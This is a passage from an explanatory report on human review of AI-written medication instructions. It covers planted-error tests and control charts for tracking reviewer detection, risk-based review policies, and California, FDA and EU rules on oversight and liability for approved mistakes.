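Once reviewers learn that fast approvals attract attention, some will wait before they click. Approval times are therefore better for choosing which instructions to audit than for judging reviewers. An auditor could recheck every impossibly fast approval of a high-alert medicine, along with a random sample of the slower ones for comparison.

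### Following detection from week to week

To see whether reviewers become complacent, a pharmacy can plot the share of planted errors they catch against the number of weeks they have used the tool. With one planted error a day, weekly results are too erratic to plot, so four-week blocks work better.

The rate will go up and down by chance, so the pharmacy needs a rule for deciding when a fall is real, which a control chart provides. According to LIMSWiki's *Control chart*, it has a centre line at the average for a reference period and limits on either side. The limits depend on how much the results normally vary, and usually lie three standard deviations from the centre. Hospitals can do this without special software. In *Errors in patient specimen collection*, Dzik, Beckman and colleagues set up control charts in a spreadsheet and tried them on records of mislabelled and wrongly collected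 blood samples from 10 hospitals.

Take a team that caught 80% of planted errors in its first few months and sees 20 in each four-week block. The lower limit is then about 53%, so the team should act if it catches 10 or fewer. But this rule reacts slowly. If the true detection rate fell to 60%, only about one block in four would be bad enough to trigger it. A second rule, which looks for 12 or fewer catches in two blocks out of three, is better at finding a moderate decline:

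| Trigger | Chance if detection is still 80% | Chance if it has fallen to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer of 20 in one block | 0.3% | 24% |
| 12 or fewer of 20 in two blocks out of three | 0.3% | 62% |

Neither rule raises false alarms often, so the team can use both. But the second needs at least eight weeks of results, and some failures need attention sooner. If a reviewer approves a planted draft that changes methotrexate from weekly to daily, the pharmacy should investigate the same day.

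A control chart detects changes in the catch rate, so it won't flag a team that has always caught half of the errors. The pharmacy therefore also has to set the lowest catch rate it will accept, ideally before it sees any results.

When a trigger goes off, the first thing to check is whether the latest planted errors were harder than the earlier ones, and the second is the workload. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, a four-month study of airport screeners, found that their hit rate held steady when the load was low or average, but that they sped up and caught fewer threats when it was high. If a pharmacy's detection rate falls in its busiest weeks, giving each reviewer fewer drafts is likely to help more than retraining.

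The pharmacy should also recheck real instructions that the team approved during the weeks of low detection, starting with those for high-alert medicines. If reviewers were missing 40% of the planted errors, they were probably missing a similar share of the AI's errors, and some patients may still be following incorrect instructions.

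## Deciding which instructions a clinician must read, and who answers for them

Suppose a clinic's tool writes 300 instructions a day, and a full check of one takes about a minute, so checking them all would take about five hours. A clinic that can't spare that much time has three main options. The reviewer can read all 300 at 15 seconds each. She can spend a minute on each of the 60 riskiest and five seconds on each of the others. Or she can read only the 60 riskiest and let the software send out the other 240 unread.

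The table assumes she catches 90% of errors in a minute, 50% in 15 seconds and 20% in five seconds. Both the rates and the clinic are invented. The last two columns show how many of every 10 errors she catches on average, depending on how many of the 10 are in the risky group.

| Policy | Reading time per day | Caught if 7 of 10 errors are in the risky group | Caught if 3 of 10 are |
|---|---|---|---|
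| Read everything | 75 minutes | 5 | 5 |
| Read by risk | 80 minutes | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| Release some unread | 60 minutes | 6.3 | 2.7 |

Reading by risk saves no time here, because the clinician spends an hour on the risky drafts and another 20 minutes looking quickly at the other 240. It catches more errors than reading everything only if the clinic can predict where the errors are. At these rates, the risky group must contain at least 43% of the errors, or at least 56% if the clinic releases the rest unread. A random selection of 60 drafts would contain only about 20%.

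### The case for each policy

A clinician who reads every draft doesn't depend on a sorting rule that might be wrong. She also sees ordinary drafts, so she has some chance of noticing when an update to the tool introduces a new kind of mistake.

But 15 seconds is only long enough to read a 60-word draft once, not to compare it with the prescription. Routine approvals also take time from other work. Opponents of SB 903, a California bill on AI in psychotherapy, objected that it would make clinicians consistently review and approve even routine AI activity, according to National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026). The governor vetoed the bill in September 2026.

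Choosing which instructions to read by risk gives the reviewer time to do the full check where a mistake could do the most harm. The obvious candidates are instructions for high-alert medicines and those with unusual directions or abbreviations that have two meanings. The clinic might add prescriptions for young children and drafts containing advice that isn't in the prescription.

The main danger is that an AI error can make a low-risk prescription dangerous. For example, "paracetamol 500 mg, 2 tabs qid prn pain" allows up to 4 g a day of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States). If the AI changes "qid", four times a day, to "every 4 hours", the patient could take 6 g a day, which can damage the liver over several days. A rule that sorts drafts by medicine name would still put this one in the low-risk group, where a clinician reviews it for five seconds.

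Sorting by the draft alone has the opposite problem, since methotrexate "once daily" looks routine. The software should therefore assess both texts and send a draft for a full check if either looks risky or if they differ in dose, route or frequency. This would catch the paracetamol error, unless the software misread "qid" the same way the AI did.

Releasing some instructions unread saves the most time, and is easiest to defend when an LLM hasn't written them. A pharmacist could approve a standard sentence in advance for each of the most common directions, which make up a large share of prescriptions, and fixed rules could then select which sentence to use. She would have read each sentence but wouldn't check its use for a particular patient. She would still need to test the rules, because they can select the wrong sentence.

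If an LLM writes a new sentence each time and no clinician reads it before release, the patient is the first person who could notice a mistake. The clinic can audit drafts afterwards to learn how common such mistakes are. Checking 10 of the 240 unread drafts each day, at a minute each, would bring the daily review time to 70 minutes. After 30 working days, the clinic would have checked 300 drafts, but even if it found no mistakes, two or three instructions a day could still be wrong.

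### When California requires a disclaimer

California's AB 3030 has applied since January 1, 2025, according to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025). It covers hospitals and other health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Under the current text of the law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1339.75*, a letter or email must begin with a prominent notice that AI generated it and explain how to contact a human. Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the text.

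AB 3030 therefore doesn't require anyone to review an AI-written instruction. A clinic can comply by sending all 300 with the notice. Review only removes the need for the notice, and the law doesn't define "read and reviewed" or set a minimum time for review.

Under the first policy, the clinic would probably leave the notice off all 300 instructions. Under the third, it would have to put the notice on the 240 that nobody read. The 240 that get five seconds each under the second policy are harder to classify, because five seconds is enough to read "Take 1 tablet by mouth twice a day" and compare it with "1 tab po bid", but not to read a paragraph about food and missed doses.

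Exempting reviewed instructions from the AI notice can leave a patient worse off after a careless review than after no review. An instruction sent without review carries a notice telling the patient that AI wrote it and whom to call. If a clinician clicks "approve" without reading the instruction properly, the patient may get the same text without the notice. A clinic could avoid this by keeping the notice on every instruction that didn't get a full check.

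The law doesn't mention medication directions or pharmacies. The directions probably count as information about a patient's health. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains that a health facility is a place that admits patients for at least 24 hours, so an ordinary community pharmacy appears to fall outside the law.

### California's new rule on professional judgment

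A second California law, AB 1979, takes effect on January 1, 2027. GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces the version the governor signed on September 30, 2026. When clinical decision support software informs a patient's care, the clinic must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". The law also prohibits clinics from using AI to perform, on its own, a clinical function that legally requires a licence.

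The statute requires only that the provider keep the ability to exercise independent judgment. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a stronger duty to ensure that she "exercises" it. An "edit" button might satisfy the statute on a narrow reading, but on a broader one, a reviewer with 15 seconds per draft has no real ability to use her judgment, even with the button.

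It is also unclear how far AB 1979 covers tools that rewrite prescriptions, because it exempts communication that doesn't involve professional judgment. Turning "po" into "by mouth" is probably exempt, but deciding whether "OD" on an eye-drop prescription means "right eye" or "once a day" probably isn't. A clinic would take a much greater legal risk by releasing the second kind of text without clinician review.

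### Pharmacists and the FDA

US states generally require a pharmacist to review a prescription before the pharmacy dispenses it, whether or not the pharmacy uses AI, although some let trained technicians do part of the final check. A pharmacy therefore can't assume it may release AI-written label directions unread. It may have more freedom with supplementary advice, but a mistake there could also harm the patient.

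The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. Federal law exempts certain software that makes recommendations to health professionals if those professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The FDA has published guidance on how it applies this exemption to clinical decision support.

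The exemption suits a program that advises a pharmacist better than one that writes text for patients. A program that only rewords a direction might not be a medical device, while one that calculates a dose is more likely to be. The developer has to determine whether its particular tool is a device, and a clinician's final approval doesn't settle that question. The condition that a clinician be able to review the basis for the program's output is a useful design test even for a tool outside the FDA's rules. If a draft says "on an empty stomach", the reviewer should be able to see the passage in the leaflet that supports it.

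### Automation bias in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text after the 2026 amendments. Developers must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, which seems to allow risk to determine which instructions a clinician must read.

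Knowing about automation bias may do little to prevent it, since a warning didn't protect Lyell's students. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act, by focusing on developers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. In a pharmacy, that context would include the length of the queue, which the pharmacy, not the developer, controls.

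Article 14 requires separate confirmation by two people only when certain systems identify a person from biometric data, such as a face. It has no such requirement for medicines.

Article 14 covers a tool that rewrites prescriptions only if the tool is high-risk, and medical use alone doesn't make it so. Such a tool would most likely qualify under the rules for products already covered by EU safety law, which include medical devices, according to itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* (2026). A tool that counts as a medical device and needs an outside safety assessment would normally be high-risk. A tool that only changes "bid" to "twice a day" may not be a medical device, but one that adds advice on doses is more likely to count as one.

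The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force on July 27, 2026 and delayed these duties. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives August 2, 2028 as the new date for AI in products under EU safety law. The date is December 2, 2027 for high-risk systems on the Act's separate list of uses, which includes some in employment and education. Article 14 therefore doesn't yet bind any developer of such a tool.

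### Who answers for an approved mistake

A pharmacist with 300 drafts to approve might spend 15 seconds on one for methotrexate and approve it, even though the draft has "once daily" where the prescription has "once weekly".

The case for holding her responsible is strong. She is a trained professional, she had both texts in front of her, and she knows that patients with arthritis take methotrexate weekly. The company that built the tool knows nothing about this patient. Doctors are in a similar position. According to the Medical Board of California's analysis, they may use AI as a tool but must meet the usual standard of care. Reis and colleagues conclude that prescribers must validate AI-written instructions, but they also call for a strategy to govern the model's performance.

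Making one person clearly responsible may also help that person concentrate. A pharmacist who expected the developer to take the blame might read less carefully, just as the nurses put less effort into shared checks.

The opposing argument is that she had little control over the conditions that led to the mistake, so her approval mainly gives everyone else someone to blame. She probably didn't choose the tool, the number of drafts or the layout of the screen. A minute on every draft would have taken five hours, and the clinic had allowed 75 minutes.

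California's legislature considered this problem in AB 2575, which the California Nurses Association co-sponsored. The bill's author, Assemblymember Ortega, said that employers press health workers to defer to AI and that workers risk being blamed when its recommendations fail (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 2575*, 2026). National Nurses United (2026) said the bill would stop developers and clinics from scapegoating health workers.

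AB 2575 would have barred developers and clinics from using a legal defence called superseding cause in cases involving clinical decision support software. In this defence, a defendant argues that someone else's later action broke the link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. In the methotrexate case, the developer might argue that the pharmacist's failure to correct "daily" was the real cause of the injury. The committee's version of the bill still let developers and clinics present evidence that the pharmacist shared the fault, so she could have remained partly liable.

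Clinicians were on both sides of the bill. The opponents included the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, as well as hospitals and businesses. They argued that the bill's rules on disclosure, liability and employment would take up time that clinicians could spend with patients.

The bill passed both chambers, but the governor vetoed it on September 30, 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 2575*, 2026). It would have banned retaliation against workers. According to Holland & Knight, the governor thought the bill's test for proving retaliation was impractical and that the labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge such cases. Neither objection concerns whether a developer should be able to blame the clinician who approved its mistake.

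Existing California law prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule would apply to both a pharmacist who used the tool and the company that built it. Without AB 2575, however, the company can still try to argue that the pharmacist's failure to correct the AI's error was a superseding cause of the harm.

### What evidence would change

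Records of review time would show whether the clinician had a realistic chance to check the draft. If the clinic allowed a minute for each methotrexate draft and she approved this one in three seconds, the case against her is much stronger. If she had to finish every draft in 15 seconds, more of the responsibility belongs to whoever set that pace.

Planted-error tests would show how often reviewers miss a particular kind of error, which review times can't show. If pharmacists with the same workload catch 95% of planted changes from "weekly" to "daily", missing one looks more like an individual lapse, although even a careful person would miss one in 20. If they catch only half, the clinic should have expected some of these errors to reach patients.

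Such a test could matter in court, because the standard of care is what a reasonably careful doctor would do "in the same or similar circumstances". A doctor could point out that careful colleagues with the same workload missed the same error. The patient's lawyer could answer that a careful doctor would have refused to approve 300 drafts at that speed. The test results wouldn't settle that argument, and a doctor who risks losing her job may not feel free to refuse.

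A clinic may hesitate to run these tests because a poor result could be used as evidence that it knew its reviewers were missing errors. But without results, it has little basis for claiming that their approval makes the instructions safe.

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, propose that institutions should rely on an AI system only as far as evidence from the intended setting supports. They focus mainly on AI conclusions about people, such as job applicants, but the principle could also apply to a clinic's claims about its reviewers. A detection rate measured in a quiet training room with 50 drafts wouldn't justify giving each reviewer 300. If detection fell at 300, the clinic would have to reduce the workload or use the tool for fewer kinds of prescription. It would also have to recheck instructions it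 had already sent.
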